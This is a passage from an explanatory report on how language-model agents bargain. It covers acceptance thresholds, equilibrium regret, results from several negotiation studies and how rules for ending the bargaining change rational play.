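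An agent can accept too little or refuse a good deal, and how much it loses from either error depends on the proposal. The losses below are for the example, where A's walk-away value is 4 and its continuation value is 5.51.

| B offers A | Worth to A | Better choice | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hat | 3 | Reject | 1 point compared with leaving, about 2.5 compared with bargaining on |
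| 1 hat, 1 book, ball | 5 | Reject | About 0.5 on average, if A's estimate is right |
| 2 hats | 6 | Accept | About 0.5 for bargaining on, 2 for walking away |

An agent can fail the person it negotiates for by accepting a deal it should reject or by missing a deal that would suit both sides. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) cites a study of consumer markets in which agents exceeded their users' budgets and, in other cases, reached deadlock even though the two sides' interests overlapped.

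Some errors are easier to detect than others. Accepting a single hat is a mistake whatever A believes about B, because A could have had 4 points by leaving. An experimenter can count such cases from the record of the game. Accepting 5 points is a mistake only if A could have expected more by continuing, and that depends on what B would have done next, which nobody observed. Most refusals are hard to judge for the same reason. Turning down two hats may have been a reasonable gamble even if the talks later collapse.

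Researchers can get around this in two ways. They can use a final offer, where the continuation value equals the walk-away value, so every answer is clearly right or wrong. Or they can measure how much payoff an agent loses through its overall strategy, without judging individual decisions.

### Measuring models as strategies

Smithline and colleagues had agents bargain over items. Payoffs shrank as bargaining went on, and each side had a set value it would receive if it walked away. An agent could therefore lose value by settling for too little, holding out too long, or leaving when a better deal was available.

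The version presented at a 2025 workshop compares nine language-model variants with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with simple hand-written rules. It also uses seven levels of prompt, with increasing amounts of strategic guidance. Each combination of model and prompt counts as one strategy, since the same model may bargain quite differently when its instructions change.

Three of the hand-written opponents expose different weaknesses in an agent. A rigid one holds to its demand, a soft one gives way, and a third walks away. An agent with no lower limit on what it accepts can look competent against the soft opponent, because it never receives an offer it should refuse. The rigid opponent makes low offers and doesn't improve them, so the same agent will end up with less than its outside offer. When the opponent walks away, the walk-away values determine the score.

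The researchers call the choice among these strategies a meta-game. They ran games between the strategies, averaged the payoffs into a table, and computed the equilibrium mixtures from it. Because each average comes from a limited number of games, they used bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the results and recalculating) to see how much the conclusions depended on chance.

### Regret at equilibrium

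The main score in such a study is regret. It measures how much a player would lose by using a given strategy when the opponent plays the equilibrium mixture. If $\sigma^*$ is that mixture and $u(s, \sigma^*)$ is the average payoff of strategy $s$ against it, then

$$\text{regret}(s) = u(\sigma^*, \sigma^*) - u(s, \sigma^*).$$

In a small invented example, every agent has a walk-away value of 2 and uses one of three strategies. A Rigid agent demands a large share and makes no concessions. A Careful agent bargains flexibly but rejects any offer below its walk-away value. An Eager agent accepts any offer. Each entry in the table is the average payoff of the strategy on the left.

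| | Against Rigid | Against Careful | Against Eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Careful | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Eager | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Two Rigid agents never agree, so each gets its walk-away value of 2. A player would gain by switching to Careful if everyone played Rigid, getting 4 instead of 2, and by switching to Rigid if everyone played Careful, getting 8 instead of 6. The equilibrium is an even mixture of the two. Against that mixture, Rigid averages $(2 + 8)/2 = 5$ and Careful averages $(4 + 6)/2 = 5$, so both have zero regret. Eager averages $(1 + 5)/2 = 3$, so its regret is 2.

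Part of Eager's regret comes from accepting 1 point against Rigid when it could walk away with 2. If it refused those offers and changed nothing else, it would average 3.5 points and its regret would fall to 1.5. The remaining regret comes from settling for 5 points against Careful, which is above its walk-away value but less than a better bargainer would get.

Simpler scoring methods would rank the agents differently. Two Eager agents get 6 points each, more than the 5 that players get at equilibrium, so a test in which each model played only a copy of itself would rank Eager level with Careful and far above Rigid. A round-robin tournament would instead overrate Rigid. Averaged over all three opponents, Rigid scores about 6.3 and Careful about 5.7, but Rigid leads only because the tournament includes Eager, which accepts anything. Nobody plays Eager at equilibrium, so Rigid loses its lead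 there.

One weakness of regret is that it depends on which strategies are in the table. If a new model is added that bargains better than all the others, the equilibrium can shift and an older model's regret can rise sharply without any change in its behavior. Regret also measures only what a strategy earns for its user, so Smithline and colleagues reported joint value and envy-freeness as well.

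### What the meta-game found

OpenAI's o3-mini had the best results in the study, both for itself and in joint value. In the workshop version, Smithline and colleagues found that o3-mini and GPT-4o combined joint value with fairness better than the other models and were the hardest to exploit. An agent in this game could evidently protect its own interests without reducing joint value.

The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against the rigid opponent. With two of the seven prompts, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted offers below its walk-away value in about half its turns against that opponent. The model only had to compare each offer with its walk-away value, which it already had, so poor judgment about the opponent cannot explain these decisions.

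An agent must value an offer correctly before it can decide whether to accept it. In one example from the study, a model miscounted a bundle of items. Valuation mistakes can lead an agent to accept an offer it should refuse or to walk away from one it should accept. Suppose A values each book at 1 point and each hat at 3, and gets 4 points by walking away. If B offers three books, worth 3 points, but A uses the hat's value for each book, A calculates 9 points and wrongly accepts. If B offers two hats, worth 6 points, but A counts only one, A calculates 3 points and wrongly walks away. In both cases A applies the acceptance rule correctly, but to the wrong value, so a prompt that only repeats the rule won't help.

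An appendix to the study covers five common mistakes. Smithline and colleagues found that more strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes, which makes it hard to describe a model's behavior without also describing its prompt. A model that breaks its own limit with one prompt and respects it with another can follow the limit but doesn't do so reliably.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. The results still show how an agent without a firm limit fails and what kind of opponent exposes the failure, but they no longer measure how well the best language models avoid it.

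### Newer models and the lower limit

The strongest evidence on newer models comes from Zhang and colleagues' price-haggling games in which no price suited both sides. The simulated counterpart never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so any agreement in these games is the language model's mistake. Each of the 13 models played 600 of these games. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no agreements, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. GLM-5.1 sometimes went past its own limit but never reached a deal.

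Most of the models also avoided the opposite error, which is failing to agree when a mutually acceptable price exists. All but one closed at least 95% of these deals. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, closed 52%, while a mechanical rule that gave up only 1% of its remaining bargaining room with each offer closed 92%. GPT-4o-mini also got poor terms in the deals it did make, capturing 36% of the surplus, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.6.

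Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause by giving the models information that they would normally have to infer. In one condition, a model received the exact probabilities that a perfect Bayesian reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden traits, which were its price limit, urgency and stance. In another, it received the traits themselves. They compared the results with those of a near-optimal policy computed from the simulator.

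Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities closed only 1% of its gap to that policy, but giving it the true traits closed the whole gap and put it ahead. A model can beat the computed policy because the policy works with a coarse grid of possibilities. Opus could therefore act well once it knew what the counterpart would accept, but struggled to choose while that was uncertain. GPT-4o-mini couldn't make use of the true traits, and almost all of its gap remained after it learned them. The newer models reliably handle the walk-away value in the acceptance rule, but they lose money on the continuation value.

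The counterpart's tone may also distort the decision. All 13 models captured less surplus when the counterpart's messages contained real clues to its stance than when the messages were bland, although extra information should not hurt a rational bargainer. The loss ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points and was statistically significant for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to friendly messages drawing excessive concessions and hostile ones making the models' play brittle.

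A price limit is easy to apply because the model only has to compare two numbers. Zhu and colleagues used business-school scenarios, some with several terms, in which an agent often has to calculate the value of a package first. They began with 232 models that responded reliably and had each one play both sides of a land sale that had no acceptable deal. Of these, 149 walked away in all six of their games, while the other 83 agreed at least once to a sale that broke one side's firm requirements.

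The study continued with 13 models, most of which had passed this screening. Each respected its walk-away value in 95% to 100% of its agreements. The four models below 99% were ERNIE-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3. They also had the four lowest scores for numerical accuracy, between 5% and 45%, while every other model scored at least 80%. This suggests that miscounting still causes some of the bad acceptances, as in the older example of the bundle. But miscounting can't fully explain how often models respect their limits, since GPT-4.1 got only about one calculation in twenty right and still respected its limit in 98% of its agreements.

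Zhu and colleagues gave the models private notes on the state of the negotiation and a plan for each round. With this aid, no model went past its walk-away value when haggling over a single price. In the scenarios with several terms, GPT-4.1's compliance with its walk-away value fell from 96.8% to 89.6%, although ERNIE-4.5's rose from 93.0% to 98.2%. The researchers think the extra text may overload weaker models when they have to calculate, which would fit GPT-4.1's fall but not ERNIE-4.5's rise.

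Capability seems to be the common factor. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts worth less than no deal. But *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that letting models think longer did not reliably improve their bargaining results. Neither these studies nor the price-haggling one tested the latest models against a rigid opponent in the item game, so they don't directly follow up on the weakness that Smithline and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 3.7.

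### Agents that rarely refuse

An agent's acceptance rate depends on the offers it receives as well as on how firm its limits are. A chip-trading experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* shows how the two interact. Crystal Qian and colleagues put players in groups of three and gave each player ten chips of every color. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar.

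On each turn, one player offered chips of one color for chips of another, and the other two decided at the same time whether to accept. If both accepted, one of them, picked at random, got the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and each player earned the increase in the value of their chips. The researchers recruited 216 people, paid them according to their gains, and then had language models and Bayesian agents play from the same starting positions.

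In the version with three colors, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible joint gain and groups of GPT-4o agents 62%. Across the versions, the Bayesian agents reached 74% to 80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 42% to 45%. People and GPT-4o had similar results but played differently. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, in extreme cases five for one, and some of its proposals would have lost it money. Other GPT-4o agents accepted most of these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the others in their groups often rejected their proposals.

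GPT-4o mostly received good offers, so its low refusal rate doesn't show that it would have accepted bad ones. Agents in an all-GPT-4o group could be generous because each gave value away as a proposer and got some back as a recipient. The researchers never mixed the three kinds of player, so they didn't test how a GPT-4o agent would do in a group with two Bayesian agents.

The Bayesian agents succeeded while accepting every trade that brought them an immediate gain. They compared each offer with keeping what they had and ignored the continuation value, which includes the prospect of a better trade later. This shortcut works better in a trading game than in the division of a single pool, because a player can usually make another trade after the first, whereas accepting a division ends the game.

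Even in the trading game, accepting an early offer can rule out a better trade later. In one game, a player valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10. It accepted nine blue chips for nine red ones, a gain of $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red, which would have brought $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. The researchers call this forced regret.

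The same game contains the opposite error. Another player turned down two green chips for three blue ones, which would have gained it 10 cents, and never made up the loss. This is unforced regret, since the player was free to accept. (Regret here means a missed opportunity within one game, judged with hindsight, and not the loss from choosing a strategy at equilibrium.)

Forced regret was common among the GPT-4o agents, which committed their chips early. Some of it would occur even in perfect play, because the player who took the $1.80 couldn't know that someone would offer $2.00 a turn later. The two errors can also differ in cost. In the example, accepting early cost 20 cents out of $2.00, while refusing lost the entire gain on offer.

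Both language models date from 2024. The researchers also tried the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini but dropped them because they couldn't reliably propose valid trades. Asking the models to generate several proposals and choose among them did not substantially improve results.

### Testing the threshold with fixed offers

An experimenter who chooses the offers can measure an agent's threshold separately from its partners' generosity. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other can only accept or refuse. There is no later round, so continuation value doesn't affect the decision. In the usual version, both players get nothing if the responder refuses, so any positive offer is better for the responder than refusing. In an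 altered version, the responder gets 40 points for refusing, so it should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above.

Twelve open-weight models each faced nine offers between 10 and 50 points, 20 times each, under both sets of payoffs. When refusing earned 40 points, only a small version of DeepSeek's R1 switched from refusing to accepting at the right offer. It refused offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. It was the only model in the group that its developers had trained to reason.

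Of the other models, two moved their threshold in the right direction but not to the right place, two moved it the wrong way, and three didn't move it. Three more had no identifiable threshold in the altered game. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the usual game, but when refusing paid 40, it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, even though both were worth less than refusing. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorized threshold, because people in ultimatum experiments tend to refuse offers below about a third of the total. The change in payoffs apparently prompted the model to apply this human threshold instead of one based on the new payoff.

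The models Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused nearly every offer in the standard ultimatum game, where refusing paid nothing. People also refuse some ultimatum offers, about 16% on average, usually to punish unfairness. But an even split isn't unfair, so a social norm learned from human data doesn't explain why these models refused nearly every offer.

Total refusal rates would not have shown most of this. In the altered game, a model that refused every offer would make the payoff-maximizing choice for at least six of the nine offers, or 67%. The median model did so only 61% of the time.

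All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about frontier models, which were much better at staying within a price limit in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. It is better evidence about models that answer without reasoning first, which developers may prefer when they need many cheap, fast decisions. Since only one of the models was trained to reason, its success could also come from something else in its training.

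### When a refusal isn't the mistake

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) recorded what happened before agents refused a deal and found that a good deal had often never come to a vote. A failed negotiation therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent refused a good deal. Ali had copies of a language model bargain for three groups and told each copy to earn as much as it could for the group it spoke for. One copy publicly asked for a plan, a second picked the only plan that would go to a vote, and then all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Bargaining between two parties works the same way, since either side can block the deal.

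In one game, the payoffs were as follows.

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requesting party voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposal would have left that party 9 points worse off than the fallback, and it had already asked for a plan that would have made all three groups better off. The vote record alone would show only that this party blocked the deal, but the mistake was the proposer's. It tried for 77 points and got 41, when it could have offered the compromise, which would have given it 57 and still left the others better off.

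The same pattern held across 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B. In every game, the party at risk of a loss asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. With the ordinary display of payoffs, the proposer put such a plan to the vote in only 6 of the 60 games. A proposer choosing at random would have done so in about 30, because two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone.

Ali then also told a second copy of the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, which it could have worked out from the payoffs it already had. Mutually beneficial agreements rose from 6 to 31, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19 to 59). Even so, the proposer only matched random choice, and putting the requested plan to the vote would have offered a mutual gain every time.

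Across both conditions, the voters approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone, and the threatened party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. But the test was easy, because each voter was given its own payoffs under both the proposal and the fallback, and no further round could follow. Ali had also chosen the model partly because it had voted correctly in an earlier screening. The result shows that a language model can vote correctly when the payoffs are worked out for it, but not how often models refuse good deals in open-ended bargaining.

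In a related experiment with GPT-4.1, giving every group a veto protected the groups from harmful deals but didn't lead the proposers to offer better ones. In games where the three groups' interests conflicted, majority voting passed 15 of 24 proposals, each at the expense of one group. When all three had to agree, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Each of these games included exactly one plan that would have benefited everyone, but under the unanimity rule the proposers put it to a final vote in only 2 of 24 cases.

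The proposers fail to apply the acceptance rule from the voters' point of view. A proposer could rule out the 77-point plan at once by checking whether each voter would get more than its fallback. Proposing is harder in the item game because the proposer doesn't know the other side's valuation or walk-away value. When an agent in that game rejects an offer and the talks collapse, an experimenter can check both agents' hidden values to see whether the offer was worth accepting and whether the proposer had passed over a division that both would have preferred.

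## How the rule for ending the bargaining changes rational play

An agent's expected payoff after refusing a proposal depends on how the game ends. Bargaining may stop after a fixed number of turns, stop at random, or continue while the payoffs shrink. Theorists have exact answers for each case, but mostly for agents that know each other's values. This section starts with that simpler setting and then considers hidden values.

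### A known last turn

On the last turn, refusing a proposal means no deal. If A makes the last proposal in the example and walk-away values are zero, A can ask for the whole pool. B gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses, so if it accepts when indifferent, A gets 10 points and B gets 0.

If B would refuse an empty share, A has to give up one unit. It should choose a book or the ball, each worth 1 point to A and 2 to B, for a result of 9–2. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, show that the same two outcomes arise with any number of identical units, with the proposer keeping either all of them or all but one.

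B could threaten to refuse anything below half. But once A has proposed 9–2, B would give up 2 points by carrying out the threat, so A has no reason to believe it. Theorists exclude such threats by looking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is its best choice at every stage of the game, including stages the players never reach. Osborne and Rubinstein note that without this requirement, any allocation in their game could be an equilibrium.

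Backward induction extends the argument to longer games by solving the last turn first and using the result as the continuation value for the turn before. If B proposes on the second-to-last turn, A can refuse, make the last proposal and take all 10 points, so A would accept only a proposal that gives it all 10. Adding more turns doesn't change this, because the last proposer can refuse every offer until the final turn. Osborne (2018) asks in the *ECO2030* lecture slides whether a chance to make a counteroffer would fix the one-sided result of the ultimatum game. If delay doesn't reduce the payoffs, the counteroffer only shifts the whole amount to the other player.

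Cao and colleagues ran into a problem when they gave their agents a fixed limit of ten turns. Agent A moved on odd turns and B on even ones, so on turn 10 B could only accept A's latest proposal or get nothing. A could wait until turn 9 and then make a lopsided demand. They call this a first-mover advantage, but it depended on the limit being even. With a limit of nine turns, B could have done the same on turn 8.

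### A chance of ending after each refusal

Now let bargaining end with probability $p$ after any refusal. If it continues, the agent can expect its continuation value $V$. If it breaks down, the agent gets its walk-away value $b$. The agent should accept a share worth $x$ when

$$x \ge (1-p)V + pb.$$

With $V = 7$, $b = 0$ and $p = 0.2$, the threshold is $0.8 \times 7 = 5.6$, so A should accept two hats, worth 6, but refuse a share worth 5. If A had an outside offer worth 4, so that $b = 4$, the threshold would rise to $5.6 + 0.8 = 6.4$, and A should refuse the two hats as well.

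The same formula gives the highest risk at which refusing still makes sense. An agent should refuse only if

$$p < \frac{V - x}{V - b}.$$

With $V = 7$ and no outside offer, A should refuse 5 points if the breakdown probability $p$ is below about 29%, and 6 points if it is below about 14%. On a known last turn, $p = 1$, so the lowest offer A should accept falls to its walk-away value.

Even a moderate breakdown risk takes away most of the last proposer's power. The table shows the backward induction repeated with a 20% chance of breakdown after every refusal before the last turn. A still makes the last proposal, and walk-away values are zero.

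| Turns left | Proposer | Value of refusing to the other side | Best proposal (A–B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 10–0 |
| 2 | B | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8–4 |
| 3 | A | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 8–4 |
| 4 | B | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 7–6 |
| 5 | A | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 7–6 |
| 6 | B | 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 | 6–8 |
| 7 | A | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | 6–8 |

With two turns left, A can refuse and have an 80% chance of taking all 10 points on the last turn, so B has to offer A at least 8. B then does best by keeping two units from the books and the ball. With six or more turns left, rational play always leads to 6–8, the deal with the highest joint value and the highest Nash product. If B makes the last proposal instead, rational play already leads to 6–8 with two turns left.

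### Rubinstein's result for a divisible pie

Backward induction starts from the last turn, so it can't be applied to a game without one. Ariel Rubinstein solved a bargaining game of this kind in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1, which they can cut anywhere, and each turn of delay multiplies the value of a deal by $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1.

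Let $s$ be the share that a proposer keeps. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one turn later and keeps $s$ then, which is worth $\delta s$ now. The current proposer therefore has to offer $\delta s$ and has no reason to offer more, so

$$s = 1 - \delta s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

This derivation shows only that the two players' strategies are consistent with each other. Rubinstein proved that no other subgame perfect equilibrium exists and that the responder accepts the first proposal. The threat of waiting determines the players' shares, even though they never wait.

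The same formula covers players who don't mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargaining driven by impatience with bargaining driven by the risk of breakdown, and finds a unique equilibrium in each. If both players get nothing when talks break down, $1 - p$ replaces $\delta$, where $p$ is the probability of breakdown after each rejected offer. The first proposer then gets $1/1.8$, or about 0.56, when $p = 0.2$, and $1/1.5$, or about 0.67, when $p = 0.5$. As the risk approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches the one with the highest Nash product.

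The equivalence requires that players care only about expected points. It also assumes that both face the same loss from a refusal. A breakdown ends the game for both sides at once, but one player may be more patient than the other. If the proposer's factor is $\delta_1$ and the responder's is $\delta_2$, the proposer gets

$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a responder with 0.8 gets about 0.71 of the good. If the factors are swapped, the proposer gets about 0.36, so patience can matter far more than going first.

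A fixed charge per turn produces much more lopsided splits than a percentage loss. Rubinstein showed that the first proposer takes the whole pie if its cost per turn is lower than the responder's. If its cost is higher, it gets only an amount equal to the responder's cost for one turn. Charging agents for each message could therefore create a very different game from shrinking payoffs by 5% a round.

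### Two kinds of walk-away value

How an outside offer affects the split depends on when an agent can use it. In *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) distinguish the payoff after an accidental breakdown from an option that a player can choose after refusing a proposal.

Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 10 points, and only the responder has an outside offer, worth 4. If the responder gets the 4 only when talks break down, and each refusal carries a 20% risk of breakdown, the responder's equilibrium share is about 6.7. This is the 4 points plus the responder's share of the other 6 under Rubinstein's formula.

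If instead delay shrinks payoffs by 20% and the responder can leave for the 4 points whenever it refuses, its share is only about 4.4. It would get the same with no outside offer, because leaving for 4 is worse than staying. The outside offer raises the responder's share only if it is worth more than 4.4. An offer worth 5, for example, would give the responder exactly 5.

The Nash product subtracts each agent's walk-away value from its payoff, which suits cases where a breakdown can force bargaining to end. It overstates the bargaining strength of an agent that has an outside offer it would never take. A benchmark that gives its agents walk-away values should therefore state whether an agent receives its value when bargaining is forced to end, when it chooses to leave, or both.

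### When the units are whole

Rubinstein's single equilibrium also depends on the players being able to divide the pie at any point. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues gives the example of a dollar that players can divide only into whole cents. If $\delta$ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues judge that the units are usually small enough for this not to matter.

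A pool of six items can't be divided as finely as a dollar. In the example, 7–6 becomes an equilibrium alongside 6–8 once the breakdown probability drops below 1/7 (about 14%). Below 10%, each of the ten Pareto-efficient splits can be an equilibrium. Suppose the risk of breakdown is 5% and both agents expect 8–4. If B asks for another book, A gets 7 by accepting but expects $0.95 \times 8 = 7.6$ by refusing. If A asks for another book, B gets 2 by accepting but expects 3.8 by refusing. Neither can gain by asking for more, and the same is true at 6–8 or even at 10–0.

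A small risk of breakdown also doesn't remove the advantage of making a known last proposal. If A makes the last proposal and each refusal carries a 5% risk, A can refuse B's offer on the turn before and still expect 9.5 units. An offer that keeps even one unit for B would leave A with at most 9, so A still ends up with everything. With whole units, the theory's prediction is clearest at moderate risks, although its link to the Nash product depends on the risk approaching zero.

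### What hidden valuations change

The threshold $(1-p)V + pb$ still applies when the agents can't see each other's values. An agent may know $p$ and $b$ from the rules, but it has to estimate $V$.

The ultimatum problem barely changes if both sides know that they will score zero without a deal. A can ask for the whole pool without knowing what B wants. If B would refuse a worthless share, A needs to offer a unit that B probably values. Of the 14 possible valuations that total 10 points, B values the ball in 12, a hat in 10 and a book in eight. The ball is also one of the units worth least to A, so A should offer it.

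Hidden values matter more if B has an outside offer worth 4 and A knows it. If A also knew B's values, it could offer a book and the ball, worth exactly 4 to B, and keep 8 for itself. If A considers all 14 valuations equally likely, the same proposal still gives it the highest average payoff, about 5.7 points, but B would accept it under only ten of them. Under the other four, the talks fail even though A chose rationally and some other division would have been acceptable to both sides.

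Rational agents can therefore fail to agree, which does not happen in Rubinstein's equilibrium. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite that full efficiency is impossible in general when a buyer and a seller have private values. Delay can also become rational, because a refusal now carries information. Turning down a decent share suggests that an agent expects to do better, so an agent with weaker prospects may also refuse in order to get a better offer.

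The outcome then depends on what each agent believes about the other and how it interprets an unexpected move. Deng and colleagues point out that if the agents know nothing about each other's values, the game is not well defined. Theorists must assume either that both agents have full information or that they share the same probabilities for each other's values. In Lin and colleagues' version of the item game, the prompt states that the pool is worth 30 points to each side, but not how the experimenter drew the values. Researchers can still check whether a model takes the ending into account, but they have no exact equilibrium to compare its play with. Stating in the prompt how the values were drawn would largely fix this.

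### The stopping rules in use

To remove the fixed last turn, Cao and colleagues drew each game's limit from 4 to 10 turns. They used a truncated Poisson distribution with a mean of 7, which makes limits near 7 the most common. Taking 7 as the rate before truncation, the relative weight of a limit of $t$ turns is $7^t/t!$. The chance that a refusal on turn $t$ ends the game is that weight divided by the total weight of all limits still possible:

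$$p_t = \frac{7^t/t!}{\sum_{k=t}^{10} 7^k/k!}.$$

The last column of the table shows the lowest share an agent should accept if continuing would give it 7 points and ending without a deal would give it zero.

| Turn | Weight of this limit | Weight of this and later limits | Chance that a refusal ends the game | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 898.9 | 11% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 140.1 | 798.9 | 18% | 5.8 |
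| 6 | 163.4 | 658.8 | 25% | 5.3 |
| 7 | 163.4 | 495.4 | 33% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 143.0 | 332.0 | 43% | 4.0 |
| 9 | 111.2 | 189.0 | 59% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 100% | 0 |

In a real game, the continuation value would fall too, so the thresholds would drop even faster. Refusing carries no risk on the first three turns, and turn 10 is still an ultimatum for any pair that reaches it. But only about 9% of games have a limit of ten turns, and the risk of an earlier end limits what A can gain by waiting. On turn 9, A has a 41% chance of being able to take everything on the next turn, so it should accept anything worth at least 4.1. Working back from there on the example pool gives an outcome of 6–8 on the first turn, compared with 10–0 under a fixed limit of ten.

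In Lin and colleagues' version, a round is one player's move. The first eight rounds carry no risk of the game being cut off, but each later round has a 20% chance of ending it. Players who haven't reached a deal by then get zero points. Once the risk begins, the game lasts five more rounds on average if nobody agrees, but it has no last round from which to work backwards. An agent that expects 7 points if the game continues should accept 5.6 (80% of 7) in round 9 and also in round 19. A rational agent therefore lowers the minimum it will accept once, when the risk begins, whereas under Cao and colleagues' rule it lowers that minimum turn by turn.

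Before the risk begins, agents lose nothing by waiting, so none should accept less than it could get later. Two agents that knew each other's values would gain nothing from the eight safe rounds. When values are hidden, the agents can use those rounds to try out different bundles and learn from the replies. But because a refusal in those rounds carries no penalty, it is weak evidence of what an agent needs. The prompt's advice to make bolder demands early therefore suits this rule but could hurt an agent under another.

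Under discounting, a deal loses value with every round of delay, starting with the first. At the 5% loss per round in Li and colleagues' team experiments, a deal in round eight was worth about 30% less than the same deal in round one. The experiments also had a ten-round limit, so the last turn was known in advance. The next table applies each rule to the example pool, assuming that the agents know each other's values and get zero if they fail to agree.

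| Rule | Chance that a refusal ends the game | Result (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of ten turns | Zero, then 100% on turn 10 | 10–0 |
| Cao and colleagues' random limit | Zero for three turns, then 11% rising to 100% | 6–8 |
| Lin and colleagues' rule | Zero for eight rounds, then 20% | 6–8 |
| 5% loss per round, at most ten rounds | Zero, then 100% in the last round | The last proposer takes everything |

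Discounting and random breakdown also produce different agreement rates, even when they give agents the same incentives. Suppose every pair would refuse two proposals before agreeing. If each refusal shrinks payoffs by 20%, all the pairs reach a deal, worth 64% of its original value. If each refusal instead carries a 20% risk of breakdown, 64% of the pairs reach a deal at full value. The average payoff is the same in both cases.

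## What agents do as the end approaches

In theory, an agent should settle for less as the risk of ending without a deal grows. To do so, it has to know the rule that ends the negotiation, track how much time or risk remains, and change what it accepts. If it fails at any of these steps, it can lose the deal, and it is often unclear from the record of the game which step failed. The most detailed attempt to separate these failures comes from negotiations timed by a real clock.

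### Seconds and turns

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as hiring manager and one as candidate. They had to agree on seven terms: salary, start date, location, vacation, training budget, first salary review and the start of insurance. On salary and location, any gain to one side was an equal loss to the other. But the manager cared more about the start date and the candidate more about vacation, so both could gain by trading one for the other. The best possible deal was worth a combined 23,800 points. Either side could leave for an outside offer worth 4,500.

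The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. The clock ran while a model generated its reply, and each message then used the time it would take to speak at 150 words a minute. A message of 93 words, the average for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, took 37 seconds of speaking time. In one condition, the agents learned only the total time, at the start. In the other, each message they received also began with the number of seconds left.

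The table shows how often talks with GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, ended in a deal. There were 100 talks for each limit and condition.

| Limit | Total time only | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All limits | 4% | 32% |

The countdown hardly changed the offers. With or without it, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, and the talks were about the same length in words. But the agents accepted 4.5% of offers with the countdown, compared with 0.6% without it. After adjusting for the time limit and the value of the offer, Sehgal and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown.

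The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of talks when the limit was five to nine turns rather than a number of seconds. In the few talks that failed, one agent had chosen its outside offer. A shortage of turns can't explain the failures under the clock, because the agents without a countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average, and five had been enough under a turn limit. But a turn limit makes the task easier in other ways, because an agent can count the messages in its transcript and write long ones without using up more of the limit.

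High agreement rates are common when negotiations are not timed. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two models. Every negotiation succeeded when the agents had to follow a structured protocol. In free conversation, the success rates were about 97% and 93% after the researchers corrected errors in the software that detected agreements. An agreement the software misses looks the same in the data as a missed deadline, so researchers need to check failed talks by hand.

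The countdown helped most when time was short but sufficient. When Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay and shortened the limits to match, the countdown raised the deal rate from 1% to 84% at 30 seconds, but only from 83% to 96% at 60 seconds. At 120 seconds or more, nearly all talks succeeded with or without it. In a harder scenario with eight terms, the countdown never raised the deal rate above 5%, so that scenario provides little evidence about whether the effect generalizes.

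### What the countdown supplies

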